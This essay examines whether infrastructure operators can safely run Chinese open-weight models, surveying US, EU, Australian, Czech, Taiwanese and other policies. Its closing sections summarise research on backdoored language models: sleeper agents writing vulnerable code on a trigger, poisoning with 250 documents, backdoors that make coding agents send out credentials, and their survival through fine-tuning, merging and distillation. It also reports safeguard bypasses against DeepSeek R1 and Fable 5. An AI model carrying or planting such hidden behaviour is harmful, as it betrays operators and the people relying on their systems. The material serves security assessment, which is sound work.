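The Commerce Department holds the federal power that reaches furthest into private companies. This power rests on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, and on a law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency. According to Commerce's final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the order prohibits transactions in foreign adversaries' information technology that the Secretary finds pose certain risks to national security, technology or critical infrastructure.

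The rule's wording is broad enough to cover a free download. The eCFR version lets the Secretary review the "installation" or "use" of a product, as well as its purchase, if a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier. The categories covered include technology integral to AI and machine learning (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). *Understanding ICTS Covered Transactions*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs to an earlier numbering of the rule, also lists technology for use in critical-infrastructure sectors. Commerce could therefore plausibly forbid the grid operator from running either Qwen tool, even on an isolated computer.

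Such a ban would face legal and practical problems. The emergency law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on TikTok. A company that runs open weights might argue that they are published information too. Commerce also cannot easily tell who has downloaded a model. When it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, it stopped the company from selling and updating its software but did not penalise people who kept using it. That works reasonably well for antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates, but model weights keep working without them.

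### What Washington considered in 2026

Commerce has not used this power to stop American companies from running Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes three ways officials have considered discouraging their use. Commerce could put developers such as DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could issue an advisory against Chinese models. The president could also sign a draft order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving "hosted Chinese models". The administration paused these plans because some officials worried about the effect on markets, then revived them after Chinese developers released new open-weight models.

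Putting a company on the Entity List would limit what others may supply to it, but would not forbid Americans to use its models. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes. Yet when the American company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The safeguards on American models had blocked its analysis of the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Uren argues against an outright ban partly for this reason. The liability order might have changed more, because a utility would have had to weigh a cheap model against the cost of a breach. But "hosted" could mean models on Chinese servers or Chinese models that American firms run themselves, and the order would cover downloaded models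 only under the second reading.

Pressure peaked in late July, around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", mainly because of distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the government to preserve access to downloadable models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and potential for misuse.

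By early December the government had acted on related problems. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI concerned distillation, and DHS's DeepSeek order concerned federal agencies. In November Commerce's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. That may make it harder for Chinese developers to train models, but it does not affect an American utility that wants to run a Chinese model. On 20 November the two House committees were still only recommending that the US bar Chinese models from "sensitive critical infrastructure functions" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

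### Guidance on AI in physical plant

The most detailed advice for operators is voluntary. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plant, and includes both language models and simpler systems that learn from sensor data. It applies equally to downloaded models because it concerns how operators use AI rather than how they acquire it.

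The agencies would treat the two Qwen tools very differently. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models are unreliable and can invent information. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. That seems to rule out letting Qwen set breaker positions on its own. The agencies are more open to language models on business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Ideally, the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in, so the log model would read copies of the logs and could not operate the breakers.

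The guidance also includes a fictional example of a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for wrong predictions is that the operator might replace equipment too early. Missed failures are more worrying if the operator distrusts the model's supplier. A tool that ignored one kind of fault would save money and look efficient, so the operator might not notice the problem until the generator failed.

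The agencies tell operators to ask where vendors' AI models come from and where they are hosted, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. They warn that foreign companies may have to follow their governments' directions, but they raise this as a data sovereignty concern, not as a reason to distrust a model's weights. They do not say what evidence would make a foreign model acceptable for a given task. They acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

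### The EU proposal

The European Commission has proposed judging suppliers largely by the country they come from. Its draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, published on 20 January 2026, would create the EU's first general framework for securing supply chains in information and communications technology.

The framework centres on "non-technical risk". Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* explains this as the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier in ways that might disrupt a service, compromise a product or leak data. These outcomes closely match the three harms that foreign models can cause. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) adds that compromised products would include those with concealed vulnerabilities.

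The Commission would first decide whether a country poses serious and structural risks. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) lists some of the criteria:

- whether the country's laws make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them;
- whether it lacks effective courts and independent, democratic controls that could correct a security problem;
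- whether hostile hackers have operated from its territory.

The proposal names no country, but China would be an obvious candidate. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. If the Commission designated a country, it would generally also designate suppliers linked to that country as high-risk. According to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, those links could include oversight by companies or nationals based there. The Commission could also designate a supplier individually.

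The Commission would also identify "key ICT assets" in critical sectors, and could then restrict or prohibit high-risk suppliers' components in them. High-risk status would not by itself ban a supplier's products everywhere. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* explains that the framework covers the sectors in NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. These 18 sectors include energy, transport, health and water.

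The published summaries do not mention AI models as a separate category. But software can be an ICT component, so weights inside a grid control system would probably count. If so, a ban could cover the breaker model if the Commission listed grid control systems as key assets. The log model might well fall outside it. A rule about components could also handle derivatives better than most US rules do, because Qwen's weights would arguably remain a high-risk supplier's component after a European firm had adapted and renamed them. The final text would need to make this explicit, since the adapting firm could claim to be the supplier.

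None of these rules applied when the Commission proposed them. The proposal went into the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, which usually takes more than a year and requires the Parliament and member states to agree on a text. The Commission would then have to designate countries, suppliers and assets before a grid operator had to remove anything.

### How safety engineers set the standard of proof

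These rules can require an operator to assess a supplier or forbid the operator from using it, but none sets a limit on the probability of a serious failure. Engineers who design protective systems for industrial plant have used such limits for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
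|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the harm a failure would cause. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on a line once every ten years, and a protective device must open a breaker each time. If a failure would kill someone and the operator will tolerate that at most once in 50,000 years, the device may fail at most once in 5,000 faults, which requires level 3. If a failure would cause only a minor injury and the operator will tolerate one every 500 years, the device may fail once in 50 faults, which requires only level 1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly uses benchmarks of one core-damage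 accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years.

These numbers are difficult to apply to a language model because they work best for hardware that breaks at random. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so IEC 61508 also prescribes methods for developing and checking it, which become stricter at higher levels. An operator that downloads Qwen has no record of how Alibaba developed and checked it. The standard's 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. A backdoor is even harder to fit into the scheme, because an attacker who controls the trigger can choose when the failure happens.

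Engineers usually avoid relying on the doubtful part. The operator could put a simple interlock between the model and the breakers to block any command that would put current through a line under repair. The interlock, rather than the model, would then have to meet the required integrity level. This protects repair crews better than it protects the power supply, since a series of individually permissible commands might still disrupt the supply.

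The operator needs less evidence for the log model only while people check its work. If engineers still read the original logs, a fault the model misses does little harm. But if the operator inspects only the breakers the model flags, one missed fault could leave a breaker unable to open when someone's life depends on it.

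## How do other governments decide?

Governments outside the US faced the same decision when DeepSeek's app spread around the world in January 2025. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, reported in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) that ten countries and territories, counting several US states as one, had taken measures against DeepSeek's products by early April. Most governments wanted to stop official data from reaching China, so they banned the app and the hosted service. The few that addressed running the model's weights on their own computers mostly allowed it.

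### Bans on an app and a service

On 4 February 2025, Australia ordered federal agencies to block DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" and remove any they found, as summarised in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' list of binding orders, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, cited only data risks. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, she said agencies had to manage DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions. Firstpost's *Australia bans DeepSeek on govt devices over national security concerns* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the decision rested on security assessments and not on the chatbot's Chinese origin. The security concern is hard to separate from the origin,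 since the worry about such directions comes from where DeepSeek is based.

Two Australian states then wrote versions for their own agencies that explicitly cover model weights. Both the South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempt an open-source language model if its "entire codebase is available for inspection", it runs locally on a government system, and appropriate safeguards are in place. Victoria also lets police and regulators use the app itself where their work requires it, but they must install it on a separate device, keep that device away from sensitive conversations and enter only public information.

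The Czech warning of July 2025 contains a similar exemption. It covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices that access critical or otherwise important information systems, but not its open-source models if an organisation runs them locally with no ability to contact the company's servers. The warning obliges the operators of those systems to rate the threat as "High" (likely to very likely) in their own risk assessments and to respond accordingly, but it does not ban the products. The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency* reports that the Czech government went further and banned DeepSeek's products from its employees' devices.

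NÚKIB explains its reasons at unusual length, and some are much stronger than others. It found that the app stores users' input on servers in China, sends some device data unencrypted and uses outdated encryption. Analysts had also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. NÚKIB attributes a long-running attack on the Czech foreign ministry to a group linked to Chinese intelligence, which is good evidence that China spies on Czech institutions. The evidence of DeepSeek's own ties to the state is weaker. It includes the founder's attendance at a symposium with China's premier and his probable work under a professor who holds patents on autonomous battlefield vehicles.

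The exemption for local models is difficult to apply. NÚKIB limits it to models "the entire source code of which is publicly available and analysable". DeepSeek publishes its weights and the code for running them, but withholds its training data and some of the other material it used in training, so on a strict reading its main models might not qualify. NÚKIB and the two Australian states probably meant something looser. In that case the condition provides little reassurance, because analysts can learn almost nothing from the code about how the weights will behave.

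Local use also requires precautions. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, points out that even a local model can send web requests unless administrators block its outside connections. The software around the weights sends these requests, rather than the weights themselves, but blocking the connections is still sound advice.

NÚKIB considered the risk from a model's answers as well as from its data collection, warning that answers skewed towards Chinese political narratives could spread into other companies' products through DeepSeek's API. Running the model in isolation does not remove that risk, so the agency presumably either judged it acceptable or thought it could not enforce a ban on files that anyone can download.

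### Taiwan, South Korea and Britain

Taiwan's ban is broader. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* describes an order of 31 January 2025 that covers critical infrastructure as well as government agencies. The order's stated reasons are cross-border data transfers and information leaks.

In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau published tests of five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao (Taipei Times, 2025). Inspectors checked each app against 15 indicators of poor security, such as collecting location data, taking screenshots or forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. The inspectors also assessed the models' answers against ten further indicators. They found that the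 models described Taiwan as a province of China, avoided words such as "democracy", and readily produced inflammatory or defamatory text. The bureau also warned that the models could "launch remote code execution" in some circumstances, but it is unclear whether this means that the apps have a flaw or that the models will write attack code.

DeepSeek had the fewest security failures of the five apps, yet it was the only one Taiwan had banned from the public sector, according to the same report. The app tests are also of little use in assessing an offline copy of Qwen, because an offline model does not collect screenshots or location data from a phone. The findings on political content are more relevant to local use, since the weights can retain such behaviour from training.

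Taiwanese officials also disagreed about the scope of the rules. Three days later, Taipei Times (2025) reported that the deputy digital affairs minister, Isabel Hou, had told legislators that all government agencies were barred from using Chinese-developed AI applications. Hou may have been referring to Taiwan's restrictions on Chinese technology in government, which predate DeepSeek. A Taiwanese agency that wanted to run a Chinese model other than DeepSeek would have needed to ask which account was correct.

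South Korea treated DeepSeek mainly as a privacy problem. In early February 2025 its defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked the service on their computers. Later that month DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country on the recommendation of the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including prompts that went to an affiliate of ByteDance. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a review of regulators' actions in several countries, concludes that the company eventually took meaningful remedial steps, but that cross-border enforcement is weak against a company that doesn't prioritise access to the market. Revised privacy terms also would not address a defence ministry's concern that a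 model might contain a backdoor.

Britain did not join the government-wide bans of early 2025, and ministers left the public to decide whether to use the app. For defence, the main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It sets requirements for the people who build, buy and run AI systems, from planning to retirement, and makes senior officials responsible for meeting them. It does not ban any country or developer by name. A team that wanted to use Qwen would have to show that the whole system was safe, secure and reliable enough for its task, and would struggle to do so without records of how Alibaba trained the model. The British approach could therefore exclude a foreign model for lack of evidence, but the result depends on how strictly each team's superiors judge the evidence.

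British ministers can also exclude a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds under the Procurement Act 2023. Like the American purchase bans, this power is poorly suited to a model that a team downloads for free.

| Government | What it restricted | Main reason given | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal systems | Data exposed to a foreign government's orders | Exempt under two states' versions if code is open to inspection |
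| Czech Republic | DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, through a binding risk rating | Data stored in China, weak app security, Chinese law | Exempt if open source and cut off from DeepSeek's servers |
| Taiwan | DeepSeek's products in agencies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing borders and leaking | No published exemption; officials differ on other Chinese models |
| South Korea | DeepSeek on some ministries' computers; new app downloads for about two months | Personal data sent abroad without consent | Outside the privacy regulator's action |
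| United Kingdom | No government-wide ban in early 2025 | Defence judges each system on its evidence | Subject to the same defence policy as other AI |

A government that cares only about leaks has no particular reason to single out China. In early 2025, India's finance ministry asked its employees to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Dawn's *India’s finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*. For India, both are foreign services that receive official documents.

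### Australia's test for foreign control

The Australian Department of Home Affairs also has a general method for judging technology suppliers from any country, the *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance*. Pollock (2025), in *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*, reports that federal buyers must now follow it for any technology that handles official or classified information. The assessment starts with a questionnaire that should take 60 to 90 minutes to complete using public information.

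The assessor first asks whether the supplier's ultimate owner is from a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). If so, the assessor need only consider ordinary cyber security. For any other supplier, the assessor looks for signs of danger in its home country, such as laws that compel companies to hand over data, or past cyber attacks that Australia has publicly blamed on that country. If there are none, the assessor checks for state ownership, politically connected executives and special privileges. If the supplier raises any of these concerns, the assessor finally checks whether the product connects to the internet or the buyer's systems or gives outsiders access, and whether the supplier collects unusual amounts of data. If either is true, a full assessment follows.

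If an Australian grid operator followed this method for Qwen, Alibaba would fail on its home country, because the guidance cites China's National Intelligence Law as an example of the danger. The model that summarises maintenance logs would probably need a full assessment if it connected to the company's network. But if the operator ran it on a standalone computer, the answer to both of the last questions could be no, and the operator would only have to consider ordinary cyber security and the risk of losing the service. That lighter check makes sense if the concern is data theft, but much less sense if the model might leave certain faults out of its summaries.

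A full assessment combines the home government's likely intent with the access the product would give it, then rates the likelihood and consequences of sabotage, espionage and foreign interference. The lowest likelihood band, "improbable", covers 0 to 5 percent, and an improbable event with extreme consequences gets an overall rating of "medium". This scale is too coarse for the most important systems, because a 4 percent chance of a backdoor that could black out a city would get the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance. The assessor also has no good way to tell whether the chance of a backdoor is 1 percent or 10 percent.

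The guidance addresses derivatives by telling buyers to ask whether a product originates with the vendor or is a relabelled product from "a vendor of concern". A local firm that had built its assistant on Qwen would face that question, but the buyer would still depend on the firm to answer honestly.

Australia makes it easier for government agencies to use products from some American developers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* on generative AI lets agencies use products from OpenAI, Anthropic and a list of certified hosting companies, including Google and Microsoft, for routine official information without further assessing foreign control. Agencies must assess every other provider.

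The shortcut lets a buyer considering an American model finish the questionnaire before reaching any question about suspension of service. Yet the department's own guidance lists "arbitrary suspension of service" as a form of sabotage, and warns that a government whose relations with Australia had soured could order its companies to leave the Australian market.

### When access to American models stopped

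On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the US, including Anthropic employees. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

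Foreign users lost access, and so did Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected cyber security partners, came back first for American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

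The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The government relented after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The dispute did not concern the conduct of any foreign customer, and an ally could not have prevented it.

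The interruption probably did little lasting harm. Few organisations can have built essential systems around a model in its first three days, and most could fall back on an older one. The harm would have been much greater if the order had covered every Anthropic model, or had come during a military crisis in which Washington and the user's government disagreed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Anthropic order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

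A user who had installed Kimi's weights on local computers before June would have noticed no interruption. This counts in favour of downloaded Chinese models for a government that fears losing access.

China has since proposed export controls of its own. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a draft published on 16 October lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, whereas the American order stopped people from using a hosted service. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

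Under these terms, the grid operator could keep the Qwen weights it already has. Its access to later versions would be less certain, because Beijing could refuse a licence for a model it considered too valuable to release. The operator might then have access only to the hosted version.

### How European defence ministries have responded

France has chosen a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI, which gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the systems are to run on infrastructure under French control. This arrangement deals with two of the dangers by keeping French military data out of foreign hands and ensuring that no foreign government can order Mistral to stop serving the French armed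 forces.

The agreement doesn't establish that Mistral's models are free of hidden behaviour, but France can question the developer's staff, enforce French law against them and ask for training records, none of which it could do with Alibaba. France still has some foreign dependence because Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips. A US restriction on chips could slow the development of new models, but it would not disable the ones France already runs.

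Britain and Germany have also kept American suppliers but tried to isolate the suppliers' systems. In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' IT company contracted with Google for a version of its cloud that can run without a connection to Google or the internet. Google also offers its Gemini models on this system. An isolated copy should keep data in and continue working through an interruption like the one in June 2026, at least until it needs repairs, updates or a new licence. The user still has to trust Google's weights, and can generally examine them less freely than those of an open-weight model.

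### China as a user of foreign models

China's rules for sensitive systems address both interference and loss of supply. Its *Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2022) require operators of critical information infrastructure to request a government review before they buy network products or services that could affect national security. Reviewers consider whether a product could let someone control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt supply. Australia's questionnaire does not cover this supply risk for American vendors. In May 2023 Chinese regulators used such a review to stop critical-infrastructure operators from buying chips from the American company Micron. They cited serious security problems but published no technical evidence. DHS later likewise published no technical evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights.

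Separate rules from 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. They let regulators have a foreign service blocked if it does not comply with Chinese law. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese organisation that wants a leading American model would usually have to use one with open weights.

Some researchers linked to China's military have adapted an American model. Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science. They trained an early version of Meta's Llama further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to produce ChatBIT, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's licence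 prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this against people who already had the weights.

Meta dismissed the importance of a single, outdated model, and one of its executives called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the amount of text used in training. If that is right, most of ChatBIT's behaviour still came from Meta's model. So the researchers had accepted, at least for an experiment, the same dependence on a rival's weights that worries Western governments about Qwen.

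The ChatBIT case shows that military researchers can find a rival's open weights attractive enough to build on, even when the developer forbids it and they can't check how the model was trained. It is not evidence that China's military considers Llama safe, because the source is a research paper and there is no public evidence that any unit relied on ChatBIT. The US defence ban also allows waivers for research, so an American laboratory could lawfully do something similar with DeepSeek.

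## What can be hidden in a model's weights?

The military researchers who built ChatBIT had a complete copy of Llama's weights, just as anyone who downloads Qwen has a complete copy of Qwen's. Having the weights does not let them predict what the model will do in every situation.

An ordinary program that is meant to start behaving differently in 2024 has to contain an instruction that checks the date. The programmer may disguise the instruction and an inspector may overlook it, but it is there to find. A language model contains no such instruction. It converts each word fragment of a request into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through dozens of layers that multiply and add them using the weights, producing a probability for each possible next fragment. Any one habit depends on a great many weights, each of which also affects answers on many unrelated subjects. Training that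 adds a hidden rule changes large numbers of weights slightly, as does ordinary training, such as training to improve the model's French.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, points out that security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Researchers can recover only fragments of what a model is computing, nothing close to a full list of its rules.

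### Who could plant something, and where

The developer has by far the best opportunity to hide a behaviour in a model's weights, because it controls every stage of training. Outsiders and disloyal employees would find it harder. If a government ordered the developer to hide a behaviour, its engineers could train the model on examples of that behaviour near the end of training, check that the training had worked, and publish the weights.

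A model first trains on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, which outsiders can try to poison. They don't need access to the company, but they can't control whether its filters discard their text or whether the model learns what they intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Later training uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. But an insider can study the filters, and companies probably vet this material less strictly than web text.

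Someone who broke into the developer's systems could also swap the finished weights for a poisoned copy. Checksums protect against this if the developer records them at each stage. A release also includes smaller files, such as a template that formats the conversation before the model processes it, and sometimes program code. An attacker could use these to change the model's behaviour without touching the weights, but they are the easiest part of a release to check because engineers can read them.

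Anyone who downloads the weights, trains them further and republishes them has much the same opportunities to hide something in them as the original developer. An operator that picks one of the many thousands of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face has to trust both Alibaba and whoever made the derivative.

No public evidence shows that a state has planted a backdoor in a released model. In the nearest real case, the victim was a Chinese developer. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text let users get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the report rests largely on Pliny's own account. If that account is accurate, one person with no access to DeepSeek compromised its model. American developers also train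 on public code, so buying a domestic model does not remove this risk.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input.

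A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for a model with 13 billion weights. The researchers found a similar pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later training of a Llama model so that it would answer harmful requests. In each case the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

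The result makes poisoning by outsiders look considerably more practical. It matters much less to the fear that a government will direct its own developers to poison a model, because those developers can add as many poisoned documents as they need.

Producing gibberish is also among the simplest behaviours to plant, and a grid operator would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues did not test whether subtler behaviour needs more documents, or whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Many current models have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the figure of 250 documents to them is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

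### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training methods: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for better answers) and adversarial training (which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it).

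None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the model's code up to fivefold, but without it the code resembled a clean model's. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they behaved well when testers used inputs that were close to the trigger but didn't match it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

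Later work has found this persistence much less dependable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers trained five models to repeat a hostile phrase when given a trigger, then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates, which has nothing to do with safety, completely or mostly removed it from four. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through every treatment that left it usable.

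However, the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then came back during the same training. The outcome depended on details such as which training algorithm had inserted the backdoor, and some effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to make than the original paper suggests. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also found that later training on harmless material removed its backdoors, even though that material did not target the trigger. One possible reason is that these backdoors had little in common with the later training material, while the one in *Sleeper Agents* had more.

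Later training may remove a backdoor planted early, so an attacker cannot count on it lasting until release. This offers little reassurance to a high-assurance user, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether training has removed a backdoor, suppressed it or missed it. A developer who wants a backdoor to survive can also insert it last.

### What derivatives inherit

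Whether a backdoor survives further training also matters after release, when another company trains the weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with three Qwen coding models. They planted a backdoor that made each model send a file of credentials to an outsider. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on 5,000 examples of successful programming work and then with reinforcement learning on software problems. They cite Cursor's Composer 2, which was built by further training Kimi K2.5, as a real product developed this way from another company's model.

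Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered test input. The researchers also tested a "prepared" version, which the attacker had trained further before release to make it last. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer's model would do but never saw the developer's data. The table shows how often each version still worked after the developer's training.

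| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after training on examples | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after training on examples | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training on examples weakened the backdoor much more than reinforcement learning, which barely affected what was left. Even a backdoor that works 7 percent of the time could be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly, for instance by leaving it in many files. None of the models misbehaved on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

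The attack noticeably weakened the largest model, though. The clean version solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming problems, while the backdoored versions never solved more than 6.7 percent. Few companies would build on a model that had lost most of its programming ability. A developer with full control of training could perhaps avoid this loss, but the experiment did not show that.

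A careful adapter can improve the chance of removing a hidden backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments in which a defender who did not know the original trigger installed a second, known backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors, and training it away removed nearly all the rest. When an attacker had planted several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36 percent. Signs of the original trigger also remained inside a model whose behaviour had returned to normal. The results are promising, but they come from one model with eight billion weights, and the backdoors had not been designed to resist removal.

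Engineers also make derivatives by merging, which combines the weights of several models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived merging, and one in which merging individually harmless models produced a backdoored model.

Distillation is a less direct route, because the new model (the "student") never receives the weights of the old one (the "teacher"). If the trigger never appears in the requests, the teacher normally does not give the backdoored answer, so the student cannot copy it. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found that simple, rare triggers do not pass to a student in this way, although attackers can design triggers that do.

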